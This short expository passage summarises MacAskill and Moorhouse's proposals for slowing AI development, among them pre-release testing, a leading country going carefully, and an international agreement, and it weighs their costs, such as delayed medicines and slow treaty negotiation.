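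Slowing AI development is harder to arrange than writing rules. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest requiring tests before release, or having a leading country use its lead to go more carefully. They also suggest speeding up some progress now, so that the change starts earlier and is less abrupt at its peak. They acknowledge that countries that ignored testing rules would gain an advantage, so the rules would probably need an international agreement. A slowdown would also delay useful medicines, and it would not stop people from finding new uses for existing models. Treaties take years to negotiate, so governments would need to start well before they were overloaded.
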